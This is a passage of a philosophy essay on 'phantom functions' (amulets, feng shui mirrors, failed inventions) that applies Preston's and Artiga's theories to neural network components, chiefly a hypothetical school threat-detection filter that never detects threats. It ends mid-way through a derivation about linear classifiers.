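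The problem about norms is at least as serious. Suppose gamblers believe that blowing on a certain brand of dice makes them land on six, and they buy enough of these dice to keep the brand in production. This use makes sense only if the dice respond to breath. By Preston's criterion, responding to breath is therefore a proper function of these dice, and every fair die of the brand fails to do what it is supposed to do. Most people would say that nothing is wrong with the dice and that the gamblers are mistaken.

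Preston might say that such dice have become a kind of lucky charm. That is plausible if shops sell them as lucky dice, because then buyers and sellers share an understanding of what the dice should do, and a disappointed gambler has someone to complain to. It is much less plausible if the manufacturer sells ordinary dice and knows nothing about the blowing. The difference seems to be whether people hold the dice to a standard, which is not part of the criterion.

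Some of the standard cases are weaker than others in this respect. Someone who buys a zapper and gets more bites than before can return it to the shop. When the palms died in the Camphor Press story, the feng shui expert blamed the office's qi rather than the remedies. If users never count anything as an object's failure, it is hard to see how their use sets a standard for it. However, one expert's excuse does not show that all feng shui is like this, and clients presumably sometimes decide that a mirror has not helped.

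Holm also objects that the criterion is inconsistent with Preston's account of how copies of a novel prototype acquire proper functions. That account is easiest to follow when the prototype works, as the new can opener did, because the copies' proper function then seems to start from something the prototype actually did. But the first amulet did not ward off evil. If copies need a successful prototype, amulets could never have acquired their phantom function. If they do not, it is unclear why it matters that the first can opener worked.

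Preston has a possible answer to the conflict when it is put this way. She can say that people usually start using a new thing because it succeeds, but that regular use gives the copies a proper function. The first can opener caught on because it opened cans, while the first amulet caught on because people thought it worked. She would need to revise her account of prototypes somewhat, but she could keep the criterion. The dice are a harder case for her because the criterion itself seems to give the wrong answer about them.

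Holm defends an account of phantom functions that Preston suggested earlier. If that account is close to Preston's 2003 position, the nazar has no proper function of protecting anyone, whatever its owners think. It can still have system functions, such as reassuring a nervous parent. This avoids the trouble with teleology and norms, but it brings back the problem that an entire culture would be wrong about what its amulets are for, as well as about whether they work.

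### Can the older theory handle amulets?

Parsons thinks Preston gave up the evolutionary theory too quickly, and argues that it can adequately account for phantom functions. Someone who agrees with him can defend this view in at least two ways.

One response is to look for an effect that amulets do have. Artiga mentions latent functions, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for useful social effects that nobody intends or recognises. A totem pole, for instance, can reinforce a group's identity even if no one in the group has thought of this effect. Similarly, if nazars calm anxious parents, or help people show that they wish a baby well, these effects may explain why people keep making them. On the evolutionary theory, nazars would then have an ordinary proper function.

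But on this view nazars work. Their function has changed from protecting babies to calming parents, which they do, so they no longer fail at anything they are supposed to do. By the same argument, the school filter's proper function could be to reassure parents and staff, which it might do very well while missing threats. That may explain why schools keep paying for the filter, but it is a poor reason to say that nothing is wrong with it.

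The other defence is to count effects that people believed earlier items had. People made more amulets because they believed earlier ones had protected their owners, so protection enters the explanation as a belief. This gives the answer most people would expect, but it gives up the requirement that the effect really happened, which distinguished the evolutionary theory from theories based on what people think and want. It also works only if such beliefs keep the amulets in production, and Preston argues that they sometimes don't.

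### Artiga's dual-aspect theory

Artiga tries to combine what is right about intentions with what is right about reproduction, without accepting two kinds of function as Preston does. On his dual-aspect theory, an effect F is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if two conditions hold:

1. People have reproduced things of the artifact's type partly because those things performed F.
2. Someone with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

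Either condition is enough to give an artifact a function, but the function is a paradigm case only when both hold. When only one holds, the function is marginal. Artiga compares marginal functions to penguins, which fall under the same concept of a bird as other birds but are not central examples of it.

The word "control" in the second condition rules out idle thoughts. Someone who decides in his living room that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest does not give it a new function, because he has no control over it. The first condition is looser than Millikan's account because it does not require earlier items to have done better than their rivals. Artiga thinks his umbrella would be for keeping off rain even if nobody had ever made another type of umbrella.

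He then considers how well some familiar examples satisfy the two conditions. People intend hammers to drive nails and have kept making them because they do, so hammers satisfy both. A rock that happens to block the wind satisfies neither, so blocking the wind is not its function. The totem pole satisfies only the condition about reproduction, and the amulet only the condition about intention. The amulet's protective function is therefore real but marginal.

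Artiga supports this with a point about explanation. If we know that an umbrella is for keeping off rain, we can predict a good deal about its shape and material, but he says we can predict hardly any of an amulet's properties if we know only that it is for protection from the evil eye. That is true of amulets in general, but the nazar is a less convincing example because its eye shape has an obvious connection with the evil eye. People's beliefs about an amulet can shape it in detail, even though the effect they believe in never happens.

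Artiga also mentions Baker's stricter view that a thing cannot malfunction if its intended function is impossible to perform. He thinks this goes too far, because an amulet is still supposed to have an effect, so we can judge it for failing to have one. But he takes Baker's view as a sign that impossible functions are not central cases.

Vermaas and Houkes's requirement of support would exclude some of these functions altogether. Its attraction is that it rules out silly cases, such as a tea bag with the function of taking someone to the moon. Artiga replies with Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy made from duck liver and heart. Its makers use a 200C dilution, which means that they dilute the ingredient to one part in a hundred 200 times in a row:

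$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{200} = \frac{1}{10^{400}}$$

The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so a dose almost certainly contains no duck. Artiga argues that scientists who say the remedy can't work still assume it is for treating illness, so they are not denying that it has a function. Nobody has made tea bags because they fly to the moon, and hardly anyone would intend to use one for that, so the theory does not need an extra rule to exclude that function.

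This answer is persuasive for remedies and amulets, which people make and use for their supposed effects. A weakness of the theory is that it treats very different failures alike. Generations of families have used nazars, and many people could say what a nazar is supposed to do. A device built in a garage last week that has never worked may have only its inventor's claim to support it. Both meet the intention condition but fail the reproduction condition, since neither has ever performed its function. Artiga's scheme therefore gives both marginal functions, although the nazar has a public standard and a market and the device has neither. Artiga allows each condition to have further dimensions, such as whether designers, producers and users all share the intention, so he could give the nazar a somewhat higher score. Preston's criterion separates the two cases directly, because only the nazar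 has a pattern of use that keeps it in production.

### When nobody believes in it

Preston argues against explaining all phantom functions by people's intentions. As Artiga reports it, people sometimes keep reproducing a thing out of tradition or deference to authority, when nobody intends to use it for F or even believes that it can do F. In those cases, nobody has an intention that could explain the phantom function.

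A bank might have a feng shui mirror in its lobby. When the mirror cracks, the building manager orders a new one because the maintenance manual requires it. Neither she nor the owner of the factory that makes the mirrors believes in qi. Many other offices also replace their mirrors because their manuals require it, and their orders keep the factory in business.

Artiga answers that the argument works only against theories that require the intention that gives a thing its function to also explain why people reproduce it. His theory doesn't require this. If the bank hires an expert who positions the new mirror to deflect qi, the expert's intention is enough to give the mirror a marginal function, even though the mirror would have been there anyway.

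That covers most real cases, since someone usually believes the object works, but it doesn't cover a mirror that nobody ever designs, makes or uses intending it to deflect qi. Such a mirror fails both of Artiga's conditions, so on his account deflecting qi is not its function. He could accept that result, but he would then be conceding that tradition alone cannot sustain a phantom function.

The case is also difficult for Preston. If no one believes in qi any more, the manager's behaviour makes sense if the mirror satisfies the manual, which it does. The phantom function may then have lapsed, leaving the mirror with an ordinary function that it performs. Preston could point out that the manual also specifies where to hang the mirror and at what angle to the door, and that these details make sense only if the mirror deflects qi. Her criterion leaves to interpretation how long an old belief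 can continue to determine a thing's function after everyone has dropped it.

An intention theory can also reply by choosing a different intention. Güngör, in *Artworks, functions, and pluralism about 'artifact'*, describes the philosopher Simon Evnine's distinction between the functions of a kind and the functions of a single item. A pen has the function of writing because its maker intended it to be a pen. If someone gives it as a present, that one pen gains the extra function of being a gift. A chair made for an exhibition, which nobody is meant to sit on, still has the function of seating one person, because its maker intended it to be a chair.

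By the same reasoning, the factory owner's mirrors have the function of deflecting qi because he intends to make feng shui mirrors, whatever he thinks about qi. This seems to answer the argument from tradition, provided that deflecting qi is already the function of the kind. On Evnine's account, a function that begins with single items comes to belong to the kind once it is widespread enough. That brings his view close to Preston's on amulets, since both make the kind's function depend on what many people do, and neither requires that amulets ever work.

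### Three cases compared

Intention theories and Preston's theory still disagree about new inventions that fail. Artiga's example is Ali Razeghi, who claimed in 2013 to have invented a time machine. Newspapers generally accepted that he had built a machine for bringing the future to the present, and questioned only whether it could do that. Artiga takes this as evidence that a new device can have a function it cannot perform. Preston can reply that the newspapers were describing Razeghi's plan. No one else was using such machines, so there was no pattern of use to give them a proper function.

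The table shows whether, under each theory, the item has the function named at the top of the column. The philosophers discuss only some of these cases, and the other verdicts follow from their theories. The bug zapper verdicts are based on the assumption that no zapper can reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby.

| Theory | Amulet: warding off evil | Bug zapper: reducing mosquitoes | First time machine: travelling in time |
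|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins: contribution to a system | No, though it may have the function of reassuring its owner | No, though it may have the function of killing insects | No |
| Evolutionary theory: past effects that explain reproduction | No, on the plainest reading, but Parsons argues that the theory can account for such cases | No, on the same reading, though killing insects may be its proper function | No |
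| Millikan: past effects or the maker's intention | Yes, if its maker intended it | Yes, if its maker intended it | Yes, from the inventor's intention |
| Baker: intention | Yes, but it cannot malfunction | Yes, but it cannot malfunction if the task is truly impossible for it | Yes, but it cannot malfunction |
| Preston in 2013: the effect that would make sense of the pattern of use | Yes, a phantom proper function | Yes, a phantom proper function | No, because there is no pattern of use |
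| Artiga: intention, reproduction or both | Yes, a marginal function | Yes, a marginal function | Yes, a marginal function |

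## Deciding whether a component has a proper function at all

According to Preston's 2013 account, nazars have a phantom function, while Razeghi's time machine has no proper function. A network component could be in either position. If it has no proper function, it cannot have a phantom function, however badly it does the task it is named for.

A component might get a proper function from its developers' intentions, from training, or from the way people copy and use it afterwards. Philosophers have discussed intention and training in AI mainly to ask whether a network's internal states can be about anything in the world. Applying their arguments to phantom functions, and Preston's account to classifiers, goes beyond what they wrote, so most of the conclusions below are inferences.

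### The developers' intention

The company that made the school filter intended it to detect threats. That intention is enough to give the filter some kind of function on Millikan's and Artiga's accounts, but not on Preston's.

An engineer who designs a toaster chooses a spring to push up the bread, but nobody chooses what most neurons in a network do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that components of opaque networks get no functions from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

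The abstract proposes a way around this. An AI system has a "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A component has the function of doing F if doing F helps the system perform its deployment function, whether or not anybody knows this. The abstract draws a comparison with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it served the builders' purpose.

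This proposal gives the school filter as a whole a function, because schools deploy it to detect threats. But it doesn't seem able to give an internal part a phantom function. Suppose the filter contains a module that the developers call the "threat detector", and no copy of the module has ever helped to detect anything. By the definition, a component has a function only if it contributes to what the system is for. The abstract does allow for malfunction, when a component fails to make its "characteristic contribution", so deployment functions can explain how a useful part breaks down. A grain of mineral that forms no plates could malfunction in this sense, because other grains do form them. But no copy of the module has ever contributed to detection, so the module has no characteristic contribution that it could fail to make.

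Hurshman's argument is weaker against parts that developers plan, such as a separate safety classifier or a module with its own labels and loss, because the engineers know what they want the part to do, much as the toaster's designer does. If intentions are enough to give a part a function, then a module intended to detect threats has that function even if it never learned to detect them. But a developer may add such a module and delete it a day later. It is hard to see why so brief an intention should mean that the module was supposed to detect threats, and not just that its developer wanted it to.

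### What training selects

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training gives functions to a network's weights in roughly the way natural selection gives functions to organs. They are discussing teleosemantics, a family of theories on which an internal state's function helps determine what it represents. On their view, arrangements of weights that reduce errors persist, as traits that increase fitness do, and an arrangement's function depends on its role in lowering the loss.

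Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that corresponded to a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. If training preserved this activity because tracking the board helped to predict legal moves, then tracking the board is a good candidate for its function.

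Goldstein and Levinstein grant that training differs from natural selection in one important way. Mutations are random, while training adjusts weights to reduce loss. They think this is irrelevant because both processes have a clear goal and can pursue it normally or abnormally.

The difference deserves a closer look in the case of phantom functions. A directed change might seem to be for the sake of an effect that hasn't happened yet, in the way that a designer's choice can be. Imagine a network with one weight, w, whose loss is w². When w is 1, the loss is 1 and the gradient is 2. The training program multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the weight. If the step size is 1.5, the new weight is

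$$w_{\text{new}} = 1 - 1.5 \times 2 = -2$$

and the loss has gone up from 1 to 4. The program changed the weight in the direction of lower loss and overshot.

A weight can have its present value because a training update moved it toward an effect that did not occur, which is not true of a random mutation. But the update moved it only toward a lower loss, and the school filter's loss is connected to threats only through the labels. So the direction of the updates can't give the filter the function of detecting threats if nothing else does.

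Some kinds of training resemble natural selection more closely. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. The weights behave like the proportions of different types in an evolving population. Even here, a response has to succeed before it can gain weight.

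### Why training alone cannot create a phantom function

These views of training lead to an argument much like the one about amulets. Neither Goldstein and Levinstein nor Grzankowski and his coauthors make it, but its first premise is close to what Goldstein and Levinstein say about weights:

1. Training gives a component the function of doing F only if doing F lowered the loss, and this helps to explain why the component has the weights it has.
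2. If F is a phantom function, nothing of the component's kind has ever done F, including its earlier versions during training.
3. An effect that never happened cannot have lowered the loss.
4. So training alone cannot give a component a phantom function.

In some networks, training does not shape the supposed threat detector at all. Let the network's final score be y = r + v × m, where m is the output of the "threat detector" module, r is what the rest of the network contributes, and v is a weight that controls how much of m reaches the score. Let u be one of the weights inside the module. The gradient for u is then a product of three rates of change:

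$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \times v \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial u}$$

The last factor is how fast the module's output changes as u changes. If v is zero and stays there, the whole product is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves u at its random starting value. If v is not zero, training adjusts u, but the module may still end up recognising long messages or messages in capital letters.

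One objection is that the toy filter surely caught some threats during training. Its weight for "kill" went up because most messages with that word were threats. Training therefore seems to have given the weight the function of flagging threats, which it does by reacting to the word.

Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, that of frogs and toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things that are often flies. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives the standard account, on which a frog's brain activity represents flies, while Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that a toad's represents small, dark, moving objects. We can likewise say that the toy filter's function is to flag threats, which it sometimes does, so the function isn't a phantom, or that its function is to flag messages with the word "kill", which it always does. Williams (2025),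 in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives a reason to take the second description seriously. A network's internal states may correspond to one thing only because that thing corresponds to a second, and the second better explains what the network does. The filter's alerts, for example, correlate with threats because certain words do.

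Training could thus give the toy filter only a function that something of its kind has performed at least once, even if the filter itself performs it imperfectly.

### Fine-tuning and the people who supply the labels

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in huge amounts of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower tasks. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that fine-tuning can give a model functions that concern the world beyond the text.

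Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word, from its ultimate functions, the broader goals it serves by doing so. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards such as truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Since the truth of an answer depends on how things are in the world, they conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing factually correct statements.

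Coelho Mollo and Millière add in a note that the system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it has this function. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. But they have this reaction because predators sometimes were there. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carried information about the world and that training or evolution selected it because that information helped. Such a state can be wrong most of the time, but its ancestors or earlier versions must have been right often enough to be selected, so on this view training can't give a model a function it has never performed.

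Other philosophers doubt that fine-tuning connects a model with the world in this way. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that language models borrow their connection to the world from the people who rate their answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) similarly concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations toward what people believe. The same worry applies to classifiers. If labellers marked every training message containing the word "shoot" as a threat, training would give a filter the function of agreeing with them, and a filter that did so perfectly would send an alert about a message that used the word to discuss basketball practice.

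Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer is reasonable when the labels are mostly right. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Labels could connect a filter with threats in the same indirect way. The answer is much weaker if the labels track the words rather than the threats.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about the world. Most of what makes these models impressive comes from pre-training. GPT-3, for example, beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning. This is less convincing as an objection about function, because a small change late in a thing's history can give it a new function. It also doesn't apply to the school filter, which learned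 entirely from labels.

### Play-Doh, WD-40 and changes after pre-training

Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a model can gain functions after pre-training, but they also consider how people use it. They compare Play-Doh with WD-40. On their account, Play-Doh became a toy because people used it as one and because the company developed it as one, with new colours and moulds. WD-40 was originally made to drive water out of machine parts, and many people now use it as a lubricant and rust remover. They find little evidence that the company has changed the basic formula to suit these uses, so they conclude that WD-40 is still "just a water displacer".

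On their view, language models are like Play-Doh. Pre-training makes a model a next-word predictor, and fine-tuning it to answer questions or give advice makes it more than that. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a model to label messages could make it a safety classifier.

It isn't clear whether fine-tuning has to succeed to give a model the function of detecting threats. If training the model with that objective is enough, the function seems to come from the developers' intention. If the training has to make the model at least somewhat better at detecting threats, a model that never learned the task doesn't gain the function. Adding fine-tuning to pre-training therefore doesn't produce a phantom function unless intention or use also contributes.

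Preston's criterion leads to a different conclusion about WD-40. If enough people buy it as a lubricant to affect how much the company makes, lubrication is one of its proper functions, even if the formula has never changed. This conclusion seems better. Someone who buys a can for a squeaking hinge, as many other customers do, has some reason to complain if the hinge still squeaks. A redesign shows that a company has noticed a new use, but that use can keep a product on sale even if the company never redesigns it. The same should hold for a classifier that people adopt for a new task without retraining it.

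### One classifier at three stages

Whether the school filter has a proper function under Preston's criterion depends on its use and the demand that use creates, so the answer can change over time even though the weights stay the same. This assumes that the filter cannot detect threats at any point.

Suppose first that the developers finish training the filter and save the weights, but lose their funding before anyone uses it. The company's backup system copies the file every night, so after a year there are 365 copies. These count as copies by Millikan's definition, but the system didn't make them because of anything people do with the filter. The filter has no pattern of use and so no proper function. Like a first can opener that fails, it isn't malfunctioning if it misses threats in a later test.

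Now suppose the company finds new funding and runs the filter for five years in a single product, a messaging app for one school district. A counsellor reads every alert and calls the family. This pattern of use makes sense only if the alerts pick out threats. Whether the filter now has a proper function depends on whether five years of running count as reproduction.

There is some reason to count these copies. Each time the server restarts, it loads a fresh copy of the weights into memory, and the company keeps restarting it because the counsellor wants the alerts. Five years of restarts could produce hundreds of copies. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow a state to get a function by helping a system's "persistence and/or reproduction", so reproduction isn't the only kind of history that philosophers accept.

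Preston's criterion requires demand that keeps people making things of a kind, and maintaining one thing is different from making another. A town can maintain the same church bell for three hundred years without anyone casting a second. Restarting the server also seems closer to maintenance than to making a new filter, so on this reading a single deployment is not enough, however long it lasts. If two more districts sign up and the company starts extra copies to serve them, then the filter's use as a threat detector has led people to make more filters, and it can begin to acquire a proper function.

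After five years of missed threats, the district could still point to the contract and the salesperson's promises. Those are good grounds for a complaint, but they depend on an agreement with one customer, not on what filters of this kind are supposed to do.

Finally, suppose other companies copy the filter into their own products, such as a school email service, a tutoring site and an app for booking the school bus. They choose it because its documentation describes it as a detector of violent threats. Their products hold back flagged messages and wake a duty officer at night, and nobody reads the messages that aren't flagged. This arrangement makes sense only if the filter detects threats, and companies keep copying the filter in order to use it this way. By Preston's criterion, detecting threats is now a proper function of the filter, but it is a phantom function because no copy can perform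 it.

The result depends on why people copy the filter. If companies install it only because an insurer requires one, and nobody looks at the alerts, satisfying the insurer explains the copies better than detecting threats does. Researchers may also download a classifier just to compare it with their own. We can't distinguish these cases by counting downloads. Preston advises looking at use, which for a classifier means finding out what happens after an alert and, perhaps more revealingly, what people stop checking when there is none.

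Parts inside a network face a further obstacle, because copying a network copies every neuron and module in it. A module called the "threat detector" might exist in a million copies only because people like the chatbot that contains it. To have a proper function of its own, the module must contribute to the demand for those copies. It might do so if engineers kept it in each new design because they believed it caught threats, or if customers paid extra for the version that had it. Separate safety classifiers often pass this test, because someone has to decide to install them. An ordinary neuron almost never does, although training may well have given it a function that it performs.

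### Architecture, weights file or product line

Preston's criterion applies to kinds of things, and a classifier belongs to several kinds at once. The choice of kind can change the verdict.

Thousands of unrelated projects might use the school filter's architecture to sort texts. The proper function of that architecture is something like sorting texts, with no special connection to threats. Even if some people use it to detect threats, other networks with the same architecture may detect them well, so detecting threats couldn't be a phantom function of the architecture.

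A kind can also consist of the exact copies of one weights file, which all have the same defects. If people copy the file because they rely on it to detect threats, detecting threats can be a phantom function. But files often have short histories. If a company releases new weights every month, each file starts as a novel prototype, and the company may withdraw it before it has a history of its own.

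The product line includes every version sold under the same name. Schools may renew their subscriptions for years while the weights change many times, which gives the line a long history of use. That history makes it easier to show that the filter has a proper function. It is harder to show that the function is a phantom, because one successful version would prove that things of this kind can perform it.

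Whether versions of a product descend from one another depends on how the company makes them. If it fine-tunes the old weights, the new version inherits most of its structure from the old one. If it trains a new network from scratch on the same messages, the new weights are not copies of the old ones, but the two versions share a source, a little as hearts do on Millikan's account. If those messages included no veiled threats, both versions are likely to miss such threats.

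Someone who could choose the kind freely could often get whatever verdict they wanted. Preston's link between function and demand suggests a way to limit this, although she did not propose it for networks. On this approach, the relevant kind is whatever people want more of. Schools that renew a subscription without checking the version number want the product, so the relevant kind is the product line. A developer who has tested one weights file and refuses all updates wants that file. If customers want different things, the same copy can have a phantom function as a member of one kind and an ordinary function that it performs badly as a member of another.

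The table shows whether detecting threats is a function of the filter at each stage, when the kind is the exact weights file. Preston and Artiga do not discuss this example, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories.

| Theory | Shelved after training | Running in one product | Copied into many products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preston in 1998: past effects that explain reproduction, with system functions alongside | No | No, though reacting to words may be its system function | No, though sending alerts may be its proper function |
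| Preston in 2013: the effect that would make sense of the pattern of use | No | Not unless this use leads people to make more copies | Yes, a phantom proper function |
| Artiga: intention, reproduction or both | Yes, a marginal function from the developers' intention | Yes, a marginal function | Yes, still marginal, though many more people share the intention |

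## Telling a phantom function from other kinds of failure

A component that fails at its task may have a phantom function, but there are four other possibilities. One copy may have a fault that the other copies lack. The whole type may do the task badly, or it may have done the task well until conditions changed. A prototype that nobody uses may have no proper function to fail at. The kind of failure affects which remedies can work. A school can reinstall a damaged threat-detection filter or wait for a better version, but neither will help if no filter of that kind can detect threats.

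Once we have chosen a kind of item and a function, F, to ask about, we can use the following questions to tell the five cases apart.

1. Do people use things of this kind in a way that makes sense only if they do F, and does this use lead people to make more of them? If not, F isn't a proper function of the kind, and a new item that can't do F is a failed prototype. The evidence is in records of who installed the item and what they do with its output.
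2. Do other copies do F when they get the same inputs? If so, this copy is malfunctioning. A side-by-side test is enough to find out.
3. Did things of this kind do F in the past, or do they still do it somewhere else? If so, conditions have changed. The way to check is to repeat an old test.
4. Do they do F at least some of the time, and more often than chance would produce? If so, the type works poorly. The evidence is the two error rates, on cases from the place where people use it.
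5. Is there a reason why nothing of this kind could do F? If so, F is a phantom function. A long run of failures can't establish this, because a very bad type also fails a lot, so we need an explanation of the failures.

You can't find out whether a component is used by testing it. Artiga imagines Otto Gideon Sundback, the inventor of the zipper, with an early prototype that doesn't work yet but that he thinks is for binding two edges. On Artiga's theory, Sundback is right about its function. On Preston's 2013 account, the prototype has no proper function because nobody is using zippers. A filter left in a drawer would get the same test scores as an identical filter used in a thousand schools, so you can't tell from the scores which of them is supposed to detect threats.

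Changed conditions are easier to identify in networks than in most artifacts, because the weights don't wear out. Suppose a school's filter caught 80% of threats in students' messages last year but catches 30% this year, after students began to write "unalive" instead of "kill". If the school runs last year's messages through the filter again and it still catches 80% of the threats, the drop came from the change in the messages.

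Even total failure doesn't prove that a function is a phantom. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a trial of facial recognition by New York's transport authority, the MTA, with a reported error rate of 100%. But facial recognition systems do identify people elsewhere, so identifying people isn't a phantom function of such systems.

Sometimes nobody has the evidence to say how well a system works. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam for a British visa. Raji and colleagues report that the system classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Experts' estimates of its error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though nobody could calculate a true-positive or false-positive rate without independent knowledge of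 who had cheated.

### Can every copy malfunction?

Exact copies of a network share the same weights, so one thorough test covers them all, and a failure that comes from training is present in every copy.

In *On malfunctioning software* (2014), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue that a copy of a program, unlike other artifacts, can't dysfunction. In their terminology, a token "dysfunctions" if it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect for tokens of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth dysfunctions because it fails to start the car more often than other motors of the same model. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if all guns of that model miss as often. Every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so no copy can do worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault. They conclude that a bad program is a badly designed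 type.

Their main example is a program meant to multiply two numbers but mistakenly written to add them, so that given 3 and 4, it returns 7. Floridi and colleagues would judge each copy of the program against addition, which it performs perfectly, so they blame the designer and not the copy. In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst similarly argues that a programmer's error can't make a machine in good physical order miscompute. He was replying to Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013), which had treated malfunction as only one of several types of miscomputation.

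The part of this argument about copies applies to trained weights, because exact copies of the school filter share any defect in their weights. The part about addition is harder to apply. A programmer wrote the instruction to add, but nobody wrote an instruction to flag a list of words, so it isn't obvious what the filter's design is.

If the weights are the design, the filter's function is to flag listed words and it can't fail, the same result that Cummins's theory gave. The filter also meets the standard if the design is the training procedure, because training did lower the loss. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), written as a dialogue, discusses the same difficulty using a mistranslation by Google Translate. One speaker points out that if training data are just another input to the program, a fault due to unsuitable data is neither a failure nor a mistake, the usual categories of programming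 error. If the data are separate from the program, developers need a specification for the data too.

Another option is to judge the filter by what its developers wanted. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term "misspecification" for a designer's mistake in implementing a task, which makes the implemented task differ from the intended one. The filter does fall short of what its developers intended, but on Preston's account their intention isn't enough to give it a proper function. She would look at how schools use the filter. If that use makes no sense unless the filter detects threats, then every copy fails to do what it is supposed to do, even though all the copies fail equally.

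In *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini (2025) also argues that the standard for a machine learning system comes from the combined uses that designers, developers and end users make of it, not from the designer alone. In one of her examples, a fault keeps both traffic lights at an intersection red for a few extra seconds, and pedestrians begin to cross during that time. The designers may eventually add the extra seconds to the specification instead of repairing the fault. This is close to Preston's account of pipe cleaners, although Preston also requires that the new use keep the object in production.

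de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, attack the argument from another side. They say that it treats software as a self-contained unit that gives engineers complete control over a machine. In reality, software is too complex for engineers to find every fault, and running it depends on the work of many other people. The same software can therefore perform differently without any hardware failure or design error. Suppose two schools have the same filter, but one school's email system removes emoji before the filter reads a message. That school's copy may miss threats that the other copy catches. Identical weights guarantee identical failures only if everything that affects the input and the settings is identical too.

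Floridi and colleagues allow one way for a whole type to fall short. If every camera of a certain Olympus model failed to take pictures, they would say that the model was badly designed, or that it was dysfunctioning compared with the wider type "camera". By that reasoning, the school filter can dysfunction as a threat detector, provided that other threat detectors work. An amulet can't dysfunction in this way because no type of object wards off evil, which leaves no working item to compare it with and no justified expectation that it will work.

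Baker reaches the same conclusion about amulets with a different argument. She defines a malfunction as an artifact's failure to perform a physically possible intended function when a competent person tries to use the artifact in the conditions it was designed for. A car without petrol is therefore not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that a two-year-old is trying to use. A perpetual motion machine has an intended function, but it can't malfunction because no machine could perform that function.

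But Baker counts bad design as a source of malfunction, citing the Pinto, a car whose petrol tank exploded on impact. Human readers can detect threats, so the task is physically possible, and by her definition every copy of the filter can malfunction. Her usage seems better for this case, because a school whose filter misses a threat has the same complaint whether or not another school's copy would have missed it too.

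### Why a component cannot do its task

The last question in the procedure is why nothing of that kind could do F. At least four reasons are possible, and each would take a different change to overcome.

The most drastic reason a network can fail is that its target doesn't exist. If a company sold a network that measured qi from photographs of rooms, more data or a larger network wouldn't make it work. Real products sometimes come close to this. Raji and colleagues describe some tasks as "conceptually impossible" because no plausible connection exists between the data and the thing to predict. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to infer criminality from people's faces "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between appearance and crime comes from bias in the category of criminality itself. Although crimes exist,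 there seems to be no criminal trait that shows in a face.

A target may also exist while the component's input carries no information about it. Suppose a filter receives only the length of each message, and each length is exactly as common among threats as among harmless messages. Whatever set S of lengths the filter flags,

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{threat}) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x \mid \text{threat}) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x \mid \text{harmless}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless})$$

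If a component's input contains no information about the correct answer, the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate for every possible rule, so training can't help. Usually the input contains some of the information needed, but not all of it. For example, "You won't be walking home on Friday" could be a threat or an offer of a lift, and a person who saw nothing else might not know which.

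Predictive policing has a related problem, which Raji and colleagues call practical impossibility. Developers would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, which do not and never will exist. Victims report some crimes more than others, and police find more crime where they patrol more. A network trained on this data can learn to predict recorded crime, which differs from actual crime. Raji and colleagues add that a task may be practically impossible for some developers but possible for others. For example, fragmented and often erroneous health records have made several medical tasks impossible in the United States, but the same tasks might be feasible in a country with better records.

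Sometimes the information is there but the architecture can't use it. Apprich (2018), in *Secret Agents*, recounts that Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, a network with one layer, was capable only of linear learning. Its inability to perform very simple logical operations held back research on neural networks for years. Four short messages show the limitation. "You're dead" and "You're not safe" are threats, while "You're safe" and "You're not dead" are harmless. Let d be 1 if the message contains "dead" and 0 if it contains "safe", and let n be 1 if it contains "not" and 0 otherwise. A linear filter calculates the score ad + bn + c, where a, b and c are its weights, and flags the message if the score is above zero. To get all four messages right, it needs

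$$a + c > 0, \qquad b + c > 0, \qquad c \le 0, \qquad a + b + c \le 0$$

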